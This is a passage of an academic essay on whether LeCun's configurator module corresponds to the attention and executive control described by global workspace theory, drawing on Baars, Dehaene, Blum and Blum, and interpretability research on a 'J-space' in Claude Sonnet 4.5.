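LeCun's configurator could work in the same way if a subgoal could include obtaining a piece of information, such as whether any guest refuses aubergines, and if the configurator could bring in the one module that can provide it. LeCun's remarks about routing signals are compatible with both assumptions, but he does not say that the configurator chooses the next module based on the previous module's output.

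The requirement that all this serve a complex task is the least difficult one for the view. LeCun defines the configurator as serving the task at hand, and its sequences of subgoals are meant to get the agent through tasks too complex to handle in one step. That purpose fits the requirement, but Butlin and colleagues ask for a capacity, which a design without a method for finding subgoals does not yet have.

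### The same gap in both designs

Workspace researchers lack a comparable method. Butlin and colleagues describe VanRullen and Kanai's proposal as a roadmap rather than a working system. They consider how to train its attention a substantial open question, especially how to train it to produce the sequences of operations that a long task needs. The obstacle is the training rather than the architecture. The system might learn to call on one module after another if doing so improved its performance, and the challenge is to devise training in which it does.

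VanRullen and Kanai raise the same problem when they ask what objective function, the quantity that training tries to improve, would teach attention to select the right information. Their candidates include self-prediction, survival, reward and progress in learning. In VanRullen's later account, a module may be admitted because its information is salient, because it is useful at that moment, or because it is one step in a planned series of operations. A trained controller would have to handle all three cases. VanRullen's group has built early versions of such a controller. One picks the least noisy of several sources, and another adds numbers by repeatedly calling a module that counts up. The adding system carries out a sequence, but calling one module repeatedly is much easier than choosing which of many to call next.

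In 2022 LeCun left open how the configurator could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. This problem resembles choosing which modules to query, because in both a controller has to choose a series of steps whose value may become clear only at the end. Asking whether a guest dislikes aubergines is worthwhile only if the answer can still change the menu, and looking for a screw is worthwhile only if the robot then uses it. Trying every series is impractical. With six modules and eight queries there are 6⁸ possible sequences, or about 1.7 million, and LeCun's subgoals don't even come from a fixed list.

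This is only weak evidence that the two research traditions are trying to build the same thing, because any agent that carries out long tasks has to put its steps in order, whether or not it has a workspace. For example, a planner that follows written instructions has to order its own steps once the instructions run out.

### A controller without a workspace

The argument for the match relies on a definition of attention that leaves out the workspace. But the fourth condition, state-dependent attention, requires the capacity "to use the workspace" to query modules. Each condition builds on the one before, so a system can have state-dependent attention in this sense only if it already has a limited workspace and broadcast.

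A controller could have a separate connection to every module but no shared store. It could read each module's state, adjust each module for the next step and get the system through a complex task. It would then satisfy every part of the condition except the reference to a workspace. But when perception detected a screw, only the modules directly connected to perception would receive that information. Nothing would make it available to memory, planning and speech alike, and according to the theory, being conscious of the screw consists in that availability. The controller would therefore lack what the condition is meant to capture.

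Butlin and colleagues discuss a real example of the difficulty in transformers, the networks behind large language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running set of representations, known as the residual stream, and adds its results to it. If the stream counted as a workspace, the network would seem to have state-dependent attention, because what a layer adds depends on what earlier layers have put there. But Butlin and colleagues consider the case for calling it a workspace weak, because the stream is a series of layers rather than a single store, and no module both writes to it and receives information back from it. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, but they have no distinct workspace for it to serve.

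*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) proposes an architecture in which attention helps select what enters a workspace. The architecture is for a language agent, a system built around a language model, and has modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. These modules submit information to a competition function. The importance a module assigns to its own information acts as bottom-up attention, and the information's relevance to the agent's current situation acts as top-down attention. The winning information enters a central workspace, which broadcasts it back to the belief module and the desire-and-plan module. LeCun, by contrast, does not describe his modules' outputs competing for entry to anything.

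A defender can reply that LeCun's agent does have a shared store, its estimate of the state of the world. The world model, the cost module and the actor's policy all take this estimate as input, so the agent would not need the translation that VanRullen and Kanai's workspace performs.

LeCun also suggests keeping the estimate in a writable memory. If someone moves a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the agent updates its entries for the bottle and the two rooms and leaves the rest alone. Each entry j has a key kⱼ, which identifies it, and a value vⱼ, which describes its current state. A query q retrieves

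Mem(q) = Σⱼ cⱼvⱼ,

where cⱼ is larger the better kⱼ matches q, and normalisation makes the entries compete. This is almost the formula that Butlin and colleagues suggest for attention in a workspace. On this reading, the configurator would control what enters the workspace by priming perception, and the fourth condition's reference to a workspace would have something to refer to.

The reply depends on a good deal that LeCun does not specify. The store would need a limited capacity, but his memory can create a new entry whenever a query matches no existing key, so new content need not displace old content. Priming might impose a limit indirectly, if perception extracted very little for each task. The store's contents would also have to reach every module, including perception. LeCun has the configurator send settings to perception, but he describes no route for sending the estimated state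 of the world back to it, though an engineer could add one. Perceiver falls short of global broadcast partly because it lacks a similar route. LeCun also calls the memory's role in representing beliefs about the world "somewhat fuzzy", and Meta AI listed its use for tracking the state of the world among the parts of the design that remained to be defined.

Even if a store met all these requirements, the configurator would not be its attention mechanism. In LeCun's description, the world model sends queries to the memory and writes new values into it, while the critic and the actor's policy retrieve information from it. He does not describe the configurator as sending queries. The competition happens when queries are matched with keys, and the configurator affects it only indirectly, by changing what perception extracts and how the world model operates.

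## The view that the configurator is an executive outside the workspace

The configurator sends no queries to a shared store, but this is a problem only if its job is to select what enters a workspace. On a second view, it instead shapes what becomes conscious by setting the conditions under which contents compete, while working from outside the workspace with settings that are never conscious. This view is also a reconstruction, combining LeCun's description of the configurator as executive control with Baars's account of the unconscious processes that shape conscious ones.

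### Behind the scenes in Baars's theatre

*In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) compares the mind to a theatre. The stage is working memory, which holds a handful of items. Attention is a spotlight, and only what it lights up is conscious. The audience in the dark is made up of unconscious specialised systems, which all receive whatever happens in the light. Behind the scenes, a director, a playwright and scene setters determine much of what appears on stage, but the audience never sees them.

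Baars calls these hidden influences contexts, meaning unconscious systems that shape conscious events. Someone who reads "tennis: set" thinks of part of a match, and someone who reads "jet: set" thinks of glamorous people. The first word favours one meaning, and the others never come to mind. Perception has contexts too, such as the assumption that light comes from above, which is why a face lit from below can be hard to recognise.

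Goal contexts are the closest match for the configurator. Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, defines a goal context as a representation of a person's own future actions that constrains conscious images of a goal "without itself being conscious". A person who intends to stop at the supermarket on the way home doesn't have to keep thinking about it, but the intention still affects which thoughts arise during the walk. Goal contexts form hierarchies, with larger goals governing smaller ones. Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, describe executive functions as hierarchies of this kind, and their diagram shows these functions as an unconscious component outside the workspace.

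The director in the theatre stands for these executive functions. As evidence that they work unconsciously, Baars notes that people have little access to their reasons for acting and often guess wrongly when pressed. This suggests that people report their reasons badly, but some executive decisions could still be conscious. Baars himself says only that one such decision, to rehearse a telephone number, "may not be entirely conscious".

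The configurator fits this part of the theory well. When it sets the subgoal "find the screw", it constrains what the robot plans, as a goal context would. When it primes perception for small metal objects, it acts as a perceptual context. Neither setting appears among the contents. The robot's estimate of the world may include a screw in the drawer, but it doesn't include the fact that perception is primed to find screws.

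The configurator could still be relevant to consciousness if it were outside the workspace. Baars lists several plausible conditions for a conscious event besides global access, including that unconscious constraints, or contexts, always shape it. In a 2011 preface to his 1988 book, he complained that many discussions of his theory deal with only a fifth of it. The four conditions that Butlin and colleagues derived from global workspace theory do not mention contexts. On Baars's fuller account, an agent could meet all four and still lack something that a configurator might supply.

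*Global workspace theory of consciousness* (Baars, 2005) reports that patients with damage to the visual areas that supply contents can generally notice that something is missing. Patients with damage to the parietal areas that supply a spatial context often cannot, because they have also lost the expectations that would reveal the gap. Some believe that their own left leg belongs to someone else. A faulty setting could go unnoticed in an artificial agent for a similar reason. When ConfigWM received a query about the wrong object, the planner's distance measure did not reveal the error, because the query had distorted the goal too.

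### Where the mapping strains

In Baars's 1997 account, the director and playwright listen backstage and use what they hear to improve the next performance, so executive systems receive the broadcast along with the rest of the audience. LeCun's configurator takes its input directly from the other modules, and his design has no stated workspace that could broadcast to it. The difference matters because Baars suggested in 2005 that activity in the visual areas that represent a coffee cup may not be enough for a conscious experience of it, and that the information may also have to reach executive or self-systems. On this view, an executive outside the workspace would still need to receive information from it.

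The order of events differs too. IDA, a software agent that Stan Franklin's group built on Baars's theory to assign US Navy sailors to new posts, works in cycles. Small programs compete to bring information into the workspace, which broadcasts the winning information to recruit other programs. IDA sets its goal contexts and chooses an action only after this broadcast, whereas LeCun's configurator prepares the modules before they start on a task. This conflict is less serious because goal contexts set in one cycle could influence the competition in the next. However, Baars and Franklin attribute the work of a central executive to most of the cycle, from the competition to the action, so no single component of IDA corresponds to the configurator.

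Some contexts also do more than set conditions. The 1988 book describes an "options context", which Baars likens to a computer menu. It lets a person compare two or more possible conscious contents and voluntarily select one. If the director can offer such a menu, it is involved in selecting the contents. LeCun describes nothing like this for the configurator.

A context can also become a content when events violate it. Baars's example is a story about a boy with no money who walks three hours to a shop on a hot day, buys a gallon of ice cream and takes a snow cone home to his mother. Readers become aware of assumptions that are normally unconscious, such as that buying takes money and that ice melts. LeCun describes no way for a setting to become a content like this. If a robot set to look for a screw finds that the two parts clip together, nothing in his account lets its planner reconsider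 the assumption that a screw is needed.

### Controllers that bias processing elsewhere

Psychologists had already described a controller that steers other processes without doing their work. In *Attention to Action* (1986), Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed that routine behaviour runs on schemas, learned programs for action that familiar situations trigger. When a situation triggers several schemas, they inhibit one another until one wins. A supervisory attentional system intervenes when habit is not enough, as in planning, correcting a mistake or resisting temptation. It adds activation to some schemas and inhibition to others, but the competition still determines which schema wins.

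Suppose a driver wants to stop for milk on the way home. A junction activates the schema for the usual turn at 0.8 and the schema for the turn to the shop at 0.5 (the numbers are invented), so the driver takes the usual turn out of habit. If the supervisory system adds 0.4 to the second schema, its activation rises to 0.9 and the driver turns towards the shop. Similarly, the configurator's weights on the cost module change which plan has the lowest cost, but the actor still has to find that plan.

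Norman and Shallice's supervisory system intervenes in routine behaviour only when something requires it to, whereas LeCun's configurator prepares the agent for each task and adjusts the policy for routine behaviour too. Norman and Shallice also linked the experience of willing an action to the amount of activation or inhibition that the supervisory system has to supply. On their account, people can feel the controller working, which fits poorly with an executive that operates entirely outside consciousness.

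Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen gave a neural version of control by bias in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (2001). They proposed that the prefrontal cortex maintains patterns of activity that represent goals and the means of achieving them, and that these patterns send bias signals that guide activity in other parts of the brain along the pathways the task needs. In the Stroop task, for example, a person has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, but tends to read the word because reading is more practised. Sustained prefrontal activity that represents the instruction strengthens the pathway from ink colour to speech, so that the person can name the colour. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who decides which track a train takes but does not move the train.

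Dupoux and colleagues cite this theory when they compare System M's routing with the executive functions of the prefrontal cortex. Their one-sentence comparison doesn't cover how the controller gets its rules. In Miller and Cohen's theory, the prefrontal cortex learns rules from experience, whereas simulated evolution would fix System M's rules in advance. Its bias signals also vary in strength, whereas System M mostly opens and closes pathways. The configurator can change weights and add tokens, so in this respect it is closer to Miller and Cohen's controller than System M is.

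Both theories support the idea that a controller can steer processing without holding the contents it affects, but they offer less support for placing the controller outside the workspace. Dehaene's workspace neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, where Miller and Cohen locate their goal representations. The theory of control by bias allows a pattern that represents "name the colour" to bias other areas while the workspace broadcasts it.

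### LeCun's use of C1 and C2

LeCun declines to speculate about whether a version of his architecture could have something like consciousness. He writes only that C2, or self-monitoring, is "perhaps assimilable to what the configurator module needs to do". This is the best evidence that LeCun himself would place the configurator outside the workspace, but it is a single tentative remark and depends on how he understands the terms C1 and C2.

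Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider introduced the terms C1 and C2 in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017). C1 is the global availability of information. When a driver notices the fuel light, that information has been selected and made available for further processing, so the driver can talk about it, remember it and look for a petrol station. C2 is a system's ability to monitor its own processing and obtain information about itself. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider argue that the two can occur separately. People can report something while misjudging how well they know it, which is C1 without accurate C2, and they can monitor their own performance unconsciously, which is C2 without C1.

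Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, restate C1 as the capacity to select a piece of information for deeper and more flexible processing. Once selected, the information is in the workspace, where it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. LeCun's description of C1 is narrower because it mentions only the modulation of attention. A robot that modulated its attention to find a screw, but passed the result only to the module that moves its arm, would satisfy LeCun's description but not Dehaene's definition.

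As LeCun describes C1, the configurator would contribute to it as well as to C2, because it modulates attention. This is compatible with the executive view. In Baars's 2005 account, an executive guides the spotlight of attention, so it can contribute to C1 while remaining outside the spotlight. LeCun thanks Dehaene among the people whose conversations shaped his proposal, so his sentence about C1 is more likely to be shorthand than a rival definition.

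A recent result suggests that C1 can also occur without C2 in machines. Researchers at Anthropic found a small set of internal representations, which they call the J-space, in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model can report these representations and use them in many kinds of reasoning, and Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space meets the criterion for C1. The J-space already exists in the base model, before the model is trained to act as an assistant, but at that stage it does not seem to support self-monitoring. Dehaene and Naccache see only preliminary signs of C2 in the trained assistant. If a workspace can form without self-monitoring, then a self-monitoring module, which LeCun's remark suggests the configurator might be, is an addition to a workspace and not a necessary part of it.

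### What self-monitoring would demand

C2 requires more than access to the other modules. According to Dehaene and Naccache, a system with C2 must probe its own states, judge how likely they are to achieve a goal, detect its errors and model what it knows and does not know. It must also report the results to itself in a form it can use in reasoning. They argue that a system needs such a model of its own capacities to route information flexibly. This partly supports LeCun's comparison, because routing signals is one of the configurator's jobs.

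Suppose the robot sees a small metal object in poor light. A controller that reads perception's output receives "screw". A system with C2 would also estimate how often perception is right about such objects in that light, perhaps six times in ten. If the object then failed to turn in the hole, the system would detect its mistake. Planning could use both the estimate and the detected mistake, so the robot could decide to fetch a lamp before trying again. The configurator reads the states of other modules, which provide information needed for all this, but LeCun's account includes no mechanism for turning those readings into estimates of reliability.

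Several other modules in LeCun's design contain the beginnings of self-monitoring, although his remark about C2 assigns it to the configurator. The critic predicts future discomfort, which is close to judging whether a state will lead to the goal. Intrinsic motivations can drive exploration towards situations where the world model's predictions are inexact or uncertain, which requires some measure of that uncertainty. LeCun also suggests that different values of a latent variable could represent different interpretations of an ambiguous percept, such as "screw" and "nail". These values represent ways the world might be, but not how far to trust perception.

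System M's inputs come closer, because they include confidence and prediction error. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of children who recognise that they don't understand something well enough and ask for help. A fixed table could produce the same switch by sending the agent to a teacher whenever confidence falls below some level. C2 would also require the agent to be able to reason about its low confidence, for instance by asking which part of the problem it did not understand. In the main design, System M uses the signal to choose a mode of operation, and Dupoux and colleagues describe no way for the planning systems to use it as information about the agent.

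The executive view has trouble meeting the requirement that self-knowledge be usable in reasoning. An agent that cannot reason with its configurator's estimates falls short of C2 as Dehaene and Naccache describe it. But if the agent can reason with them, the estimates are contents, and in a system with a workspace they would presumably have to enter it. The early signs of C2 in Claude do appear in the workspace. After the model fails to suppress a thought as instructed, words associated with failure, including "damn", appear in the J-space. The configurator could still be outside the workspace, but at least some of its reports about itself would have to enter it.

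In Baars's 1997 account of the theatre, the audience consists of many unconscious systems that check whatever is conscious and interrupt when they find an error, so a reader may notice a mistake in a sentence without knowing how. LeCun's remark implies that the director would do this checking instead.

### The attention schema as a test

Neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory offers a more precise test of self-monitoring. According to the theory, the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention to control that attention, much as it uses a model of the body's position to help control movement, and awareness depends on what the attention model contains. Dehaene and Naccache write that C2 connects their own theory to others, including this one. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, recommend attention models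 as a target for AI research because researchers can inspect and alter them. They set an indicator from Butlin and colleagues, a predictive model that represents attention and enables control over it, beside the state-dependent attention that global workspace theory requires, although a system could have either without the other.

To meet the indicator, a controller would need something like

f̂[t+1] = M(f[t], c[t]),

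where f[t] is the present focus of attention, c[t] is a setting the controller could send, and f̂[t+1] is the focus that the model M predicts would result. The controller could then compare settings before sending one. It might predict, for example, that priming for screws would make perception miss a warning light.

LeCun describes no such model. His world model predicts the results of actions, and he imagines agents that can turn their cameras and microphones, so the world model could predict what the agent would see if it looked to the left. But priming is a setting the configurator supplies, not an action the actor takes, and LeCun does not have the world model predict how priming affects perception. An engineer could add the setting as an input to the world model. But the agent has only one world-model engine, so predicting its own attention might compete with predicting the world.

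In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021), Wilterson and Graziano tested whether a model of attention helps a controller. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to catch a ball in a game. The agent controlled a spotlight of visual attention and had to keep it on the ball. In one condition it also received a representation of the spotlight's current state, which served as a simple attention schema. Without the schema, its input still contained enough information, in principle, to learn the task. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, report that the agent controlled its attention significantly better with the schema and performed worse when the experimenters removed it. Agents that never had the schema were also worse at learning the game.

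The experiment is good evidence that a controller of attention benefits from explicit information about what it is controlling. It is weaker evidence about predictive models, because the experimenters supplied the schema, and it described where attention was, not where a given command would send it. The configurator takes input from perception. If that input included the current focus of attention, the configurator would have much the same information as Wilterson and Graziano's agent, but it would still not satisfy the indicator, which requires prediction. As Dror and colleagues point out, the result concerns whether an attention schema is useful, not whether the agent has any subjective experience.

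Later experiments have mostly examined cooperation. Normandale and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers gave small agents a direct signal of their own and other agents' attention. They report consistent improvements on cooperative tasks, but not the size of the effects. These findings bear less directly on the configurator, which has to coordinate modules inside one agent. Normandale and colleagues also cite 2026 work suggesting that large language models can monitor and adjust their attention during a task, but they warn that a model's account of its own states may be only a story that fits the prompt.

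They propose to settle such cases by finding an internal variable that seems to represent the system's attention, changing it, and checking whether the system's priorities and reports both shift as predicted. The same procedure would work on a configurator once someone builds one. Researchers could alter its record of what perception is attending to while leaving perception itself unchanged. If the configurator then sent settings to correct a lapse of attention that had not happened, it would be using the record to control attention. If the agent also reported the lapse and planned around it, the record would be available to reasoning as well, which is what C2 requires.

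## The view that a workspace needs no separate controller

A third view is that a workspace may be able to direct itself, without a separate director like the one in Baars's theatre. On this view, attention arises from competition among the modules and from the effect of each broadcast on the next round of competition. An agent would then need no dedicated configurator, and LeCun's configurator would not correspond to the attention that global workspace theory describes. Parts of this view have been published, but its application to LeCun's design is a reconstruction.

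### A tournament in place of an executive

In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum (2024) describe the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model that draws on Baars's theatre but omits what they call the "ill-defined Central Executive" of other workspace models. Its stage is a buffer that holds one item at a time. Its audience is 2²⁴ (about 17 million) processors, which do all the computing and compete for the stage.

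At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a chunk containing a short message, the processor's address, the time, and a value, which is a positive or negative number that reflects the message's importance and tone. The chunks compete in pairs in a knockout tournament. If two chunks have strengths f₁ and f₂, the first wins with probability f₁ / (f₁ + f₂). In the simplest version, a chunk's initial strength is the size of its value, ignoring the sign. The winner enters the next round with a strength of f₁ + f₂.

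Suppose the robot that needs a screw had only four processors (the numbers are invented). Vision submits "screw in the drawer" with a value of +4, and a battery gauge submits "charge is low" with −3. Memory submits "these parts need a screw" with +2, and hearing submits "a door closed" with +1. Vision meets the battery gauge, and memory meets hearing. Vision wins its match with probability 4/7 and enters the final with a strength of 4 + 3 = 7. The winner of the other match enters with 2 + 1 = 3. Vision's chance of winning the tournament is therefore

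4/7 × 7/10 = 4/10.

The same calculation gives the battery gauge 3/10, memory 2/10 and hearing 1/10, so each chunk's chance equals its share of the total strength. Blum and Blum prove that this holds in general, however the processors are arranged. For example, if vision had competed with hearing first, vision's chance would still have been 4/5 × 5/10 = 4/10.

The winning chunk then goes to every processor at once. No component has to compare all the candidates, because each match uses only two numbers and a random draw.

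The processors' responses to a broadcast give the machine its direction. Each processor spends some of its spare time on the winning chunk, and more if the chunk's value is large. Blum and Blum give the example of someone at a party who can't remember an acquaintance's name. One processor's request for the name reaches the stage. Another processor responds that they met in a neuroscience class, which prompts a third to retrieve the fact that she is interested in consciousness. A processor suggests that her name begins with S, another rates T as more likely, and a final one supplies "Tina". This resembles the succession of queries that Butlin and colleagues require of state-dependent attention, yet no processor planned it. Each processor also has a learning algorithm that corrects the values it assigns, so the one that suggested S will give its suggestions less weight in future.

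One number in the model does work like a configurator's setting. In a more general version, a chunk enters the tournament with strength

f = |value| + d × value,

where d is a constant between −1 and 1 that Blum and Blum call the machine's disposition. With d = 0.5, the four strengths in the example become 6, 1.5, 3 and 1.5, and the battery warning's chance of winning falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent. The disposition contains no message, but it changes which messages win. However, no part of the machine can adjust it. At d = −1, only negative chunks can win as long as there are any, and the machine needs a reboot to escape. A configurator that could change d would make the reboot unnecessary.

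The theorem shows that a machine can select and broadcast contents without an executive. Only a working system could show whether the processors would learn values good enough to get a robot through a long task.

### A network that found its own rule

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, built the Stroop simulation in which a workspace performs some of the control itself. Their network had four input units for colour words, four for ink colours and four output units for naming colours. Both kinds of input unit connected directly to the output units, but the connections from the word units were stronger. Workspace units had random connections to and from the other units. Through these connections, workspace activity could up to double a unit's input or suppress that input completely.

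Reward and vigilance signals regulated the workspace. After an error, the reward signal halved the strength of the connections between workspace units that had just been active together, which made their pattern unstable. After a correct answer, the connections recovered. Vigilance, which made the whole workspace more active, rose halfway to its maximum of 1 after each error and fell by 10% after each correct answer. For example, an error would raise it from 0.4 to 0.7, and a correct answer would then lower it to 0.63.

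The network could do routine tasks through its direct connections, without the workspace. After 20 trials, the researchers switched the task without warning to naming the ink colour of a word that named a different colour. At first the network kept reading the word. Its errors raised vigilance, and for about 30 trials the pattern of activity in the workspace varied partly at random. Patterns that led to errors tended not to recur. The workspace then settled into a pattern that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. From then on, any lapse in workspace activity caused an error, until practice had strengthened the direct connections from colours to names enough that the network no longer needed the workspace.

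In this simulation, the workspace pattern did the configuring by strengthening one pathway and weakening another. Reward and vigilance determined whether the pattern stayed, through fixed rules that did not involve words or colours. The researchers set the goal by deciding which answers to reward.

The search was easy, however, because the network only had to favour one of two pathways, and its random connections made it likely that some group of workspace units already did so. Even then, it needed about 30 trials to find a rule that a person can follow as soon as someone states it. A robot that had to arrive at "find the screw" this way would have far more patterns to try and would rarely be rewarded. Dehaene and colleagues leave open how varied the initial connections must be for a network to learn many tasks. They also suggest that workspace neurons may form nested, specialised circuits,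 which would allow for a controller inside the workspace.

### Selection in Claude's J-space

A much larger network has developed task-dependent selection without anyone designing it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe how they found the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one at every layer by a long vector called an activation. Since people can report what is in their workspace, the researchers looked for parts of the activation that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

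J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation of a token at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects that are peculiar to one text and leaves a general readiness to say the word. From J_ℓ the researchers obtained one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. The J-space consists of the activations that a small number of these vectors, typically no more than 25, can produce when added together.

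The method ensures that the J-space has some connection with speech, but not that the model reasons with it. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The vector for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the vector for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials.

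One swap could also affect many operations, as broadcast requires. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the original concept had been only weakly active in the J-space.

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues took representations of unspoken intermediate concepts, such as the spider, and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, which carried most of the variance, changed it in 28 per cent. That fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also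 stopped the change from spreading to the J-space.

An instruction can bring information into the J-space that otherwise stays out, which is the finding most relevant to the configurator. To break lines at the right width, the model must track how many characters they contain. When it was only continuing a passage, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the character count, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt, and the model answered 46. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the model answered F. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed these answers to 65 and S but did not move the line break. Results were similar across eleven passages.

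A grammar experiment gave the same result. The model could correctly continue a passage with an adjective while the word "adjective" stayed out of the J-space. When the task was to name the part of speech instead, the word entered the J-space as the model read the same passage. In both experiments, the model used the information regardless of the question, but the question determined whether the information entered the J-space. This is top-down selection without a module built to perform it.

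Training may still have produced a controller inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues write that something like attentional selection seems to be operating, but they have not identified the mechanism. They did find a small group of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to later ones, that are especially good at relaying J-space contents. In one experiment, they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. Disabling these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported the concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate. The heads help pass on J-space contents, but the experiment doesn't show that they select those contents.

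The task also came from outside the model, as a question placed before the passage so that the model could use it while reading. LeCun's configurator would steer a transformer in much the same way, by adding tokens. By this comparison, whoever writes the question does part of the configurator's job by choosing the task, and the trained network works out what the task requires.

Contents of the J-space can also take part in executive control, according to an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name a different country. When the researchers removed the vector for "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace, the model mistakenly named France about five times as often. It could still name France when asked to. Holding back an obvious answer is a typical executive function, and here it depended on having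 "France" in the workspace.

### Ignition, capacity and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research, but they have reservations about how closely it matches the brain's workspace. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, the all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model inputs that blended the names of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched abruptly from one country to the other at a threshold. The model also did somewhat worse at mental arithmetic when it had to hold another concept at the same time, which suggests that the two competed for space.

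A second concern was capacity, since about 25 vectors can be active at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But many of the vectors represent aspects of one idea, such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the model has read "shark". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point across all the layers, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the system's capacity is limited but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

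The lack of recurrence matters more for the view that attention arises from competition and feedback. In the brain, loops between regions sustain a content and let it influence earlier stages of processing, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache suggest two partial substitutes. Successive layers may act like successive moments in time, and the model's output returns to it as input. But neither lets a late layer revise what an early layer has done with the same token. The model also has no obviously separate input modules to compete with one another. The J-space is therefore good evidence that training can produce task-dependent selection without a designed controller, but weaker evidence for the cycle of competition and broadcast in the Conscious Turing Machine.

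### What configures the configurator?

A separate controller can lead to an infinite regress. LeCun's world model needs a configurator because it serves many tasks. But the configurator must also serve many tasks, since finding a screw requires different settings from tightening it. If anything that serves many tasks needs a configurator, the configurator needs its own, and so on. Naming a module that makes the right choices also does not explain how it makes them. The regress argument is a reconstruction, though it fits the complaint that central executives are ill-defined.

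The regress stops if some controller can serve many tasks without adjustment. A thermostat turns the heating on or off as the temperature changes, but its rule stays the same. A configurator could similarly be a fixed function g,

settings = g(task, state),

which gives different settings for different tasks without itself changing. What needs explaining is then where a good g comes from.

System M's hardwired policy is one possible answer, and the vigilance rule in the 1998 simulation is a simpler one. Another is the conflict monitoring hypothesis of Botvinick and colleagues, which *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety* summarises. In their models of the Stroop task, a monitoring unit calculates how strongly incompatible responses are active at the same time, and the amount of conflict regulates the amount of top-down control. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and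 Cognitive Control* describes a similar division in the brain, where the anterior cingulate cortex monitors the need for control and the prefrontal cortex exerts it. Nothing has to configure such a monitor, because it performs the same calculation in every task. But the amount of conflict between "red" and "green" indicates only how much control to apply, not whether to favour the ink or the word. A simple hardwired rule therefore ends the regress but does not explain how a configurator would choose subgoals.

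A learned policy could do more. Training would adjust g until its settings led to success, perhaps using a rule as simple as the reward rule of 1998. But this would require a training objective, which LeCun does not supply. The evidence from Claude is encouraging, because the J-space forms while the model is learning only to predict text. However, the experiments in which a question brought information into the J-space used the fully trained assistant, so they do not show how much of this selection comes from learning to predict text alone.

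A defender of the configurator can also give both answers. Competition leads to a regress too, because something must determine the values that decide the tournament. Blum and Blum end that regress with a learning algorithm built into every processor, and LeCun could end the configurator's with a learning algorithm for one module. The regress is an objection only to a controller whose good choices have no explanation.

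### What a separate controller would add

One reason to have a controller is to keep an agent on its task. In the tournament with four processors, vision's chunk about the screw has a 40 per cent chance of winning at each tick, so its chance of winning ten times in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. For a 60 per cent chance of ten wins in a row, it would need a 95 per cent chance at each tick, which would take a strength of 114 against rivals with a combined strength of 6. The battery warning would then win only once in 40 ticks on average, so the robot would concentrate better but be less alert.

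Blum and Blum recognise an extreme case of the problem. If all the chunks have equal values, they pass through the stage at random and the machine cannot sustain attention. They propose that one processor submit a chunk strong enough to overrule the rest. In effect, a competitor then does a controller's job. But a goal can still have an effect after it leaves the stage, because every processor stores every broadcast. In the party example, the name comes to mind an hour later on the drive home.

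The 1998 network stayed on task because its active workspace units excited one another, which preserved their pattern between trials. But its vigilance fell with each success, so it was prone to lapses after a run of correct answers. Claude's J-space loses its contents more easily. When a list of animals gave way to a list of colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. The model can still return to an instruction because its attention mechanism can retrieve representations from anywhere earlier in the text, which gives it a stable record of the task outside the current contents of the workspace. That record is not enough for LeCun's configurator, which also has to determine when one subgoal is complete and what the next should be.

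LeCun's other reason for a configurator is to reuse one world model across tasks. Claude reuses one network without a purpose-built configurator, since the same weights can produce France's capital or its language, depending on the question. An engineer could similarly give LeCun's world model the current subgoal as an input and train it to adapt its own predictions.

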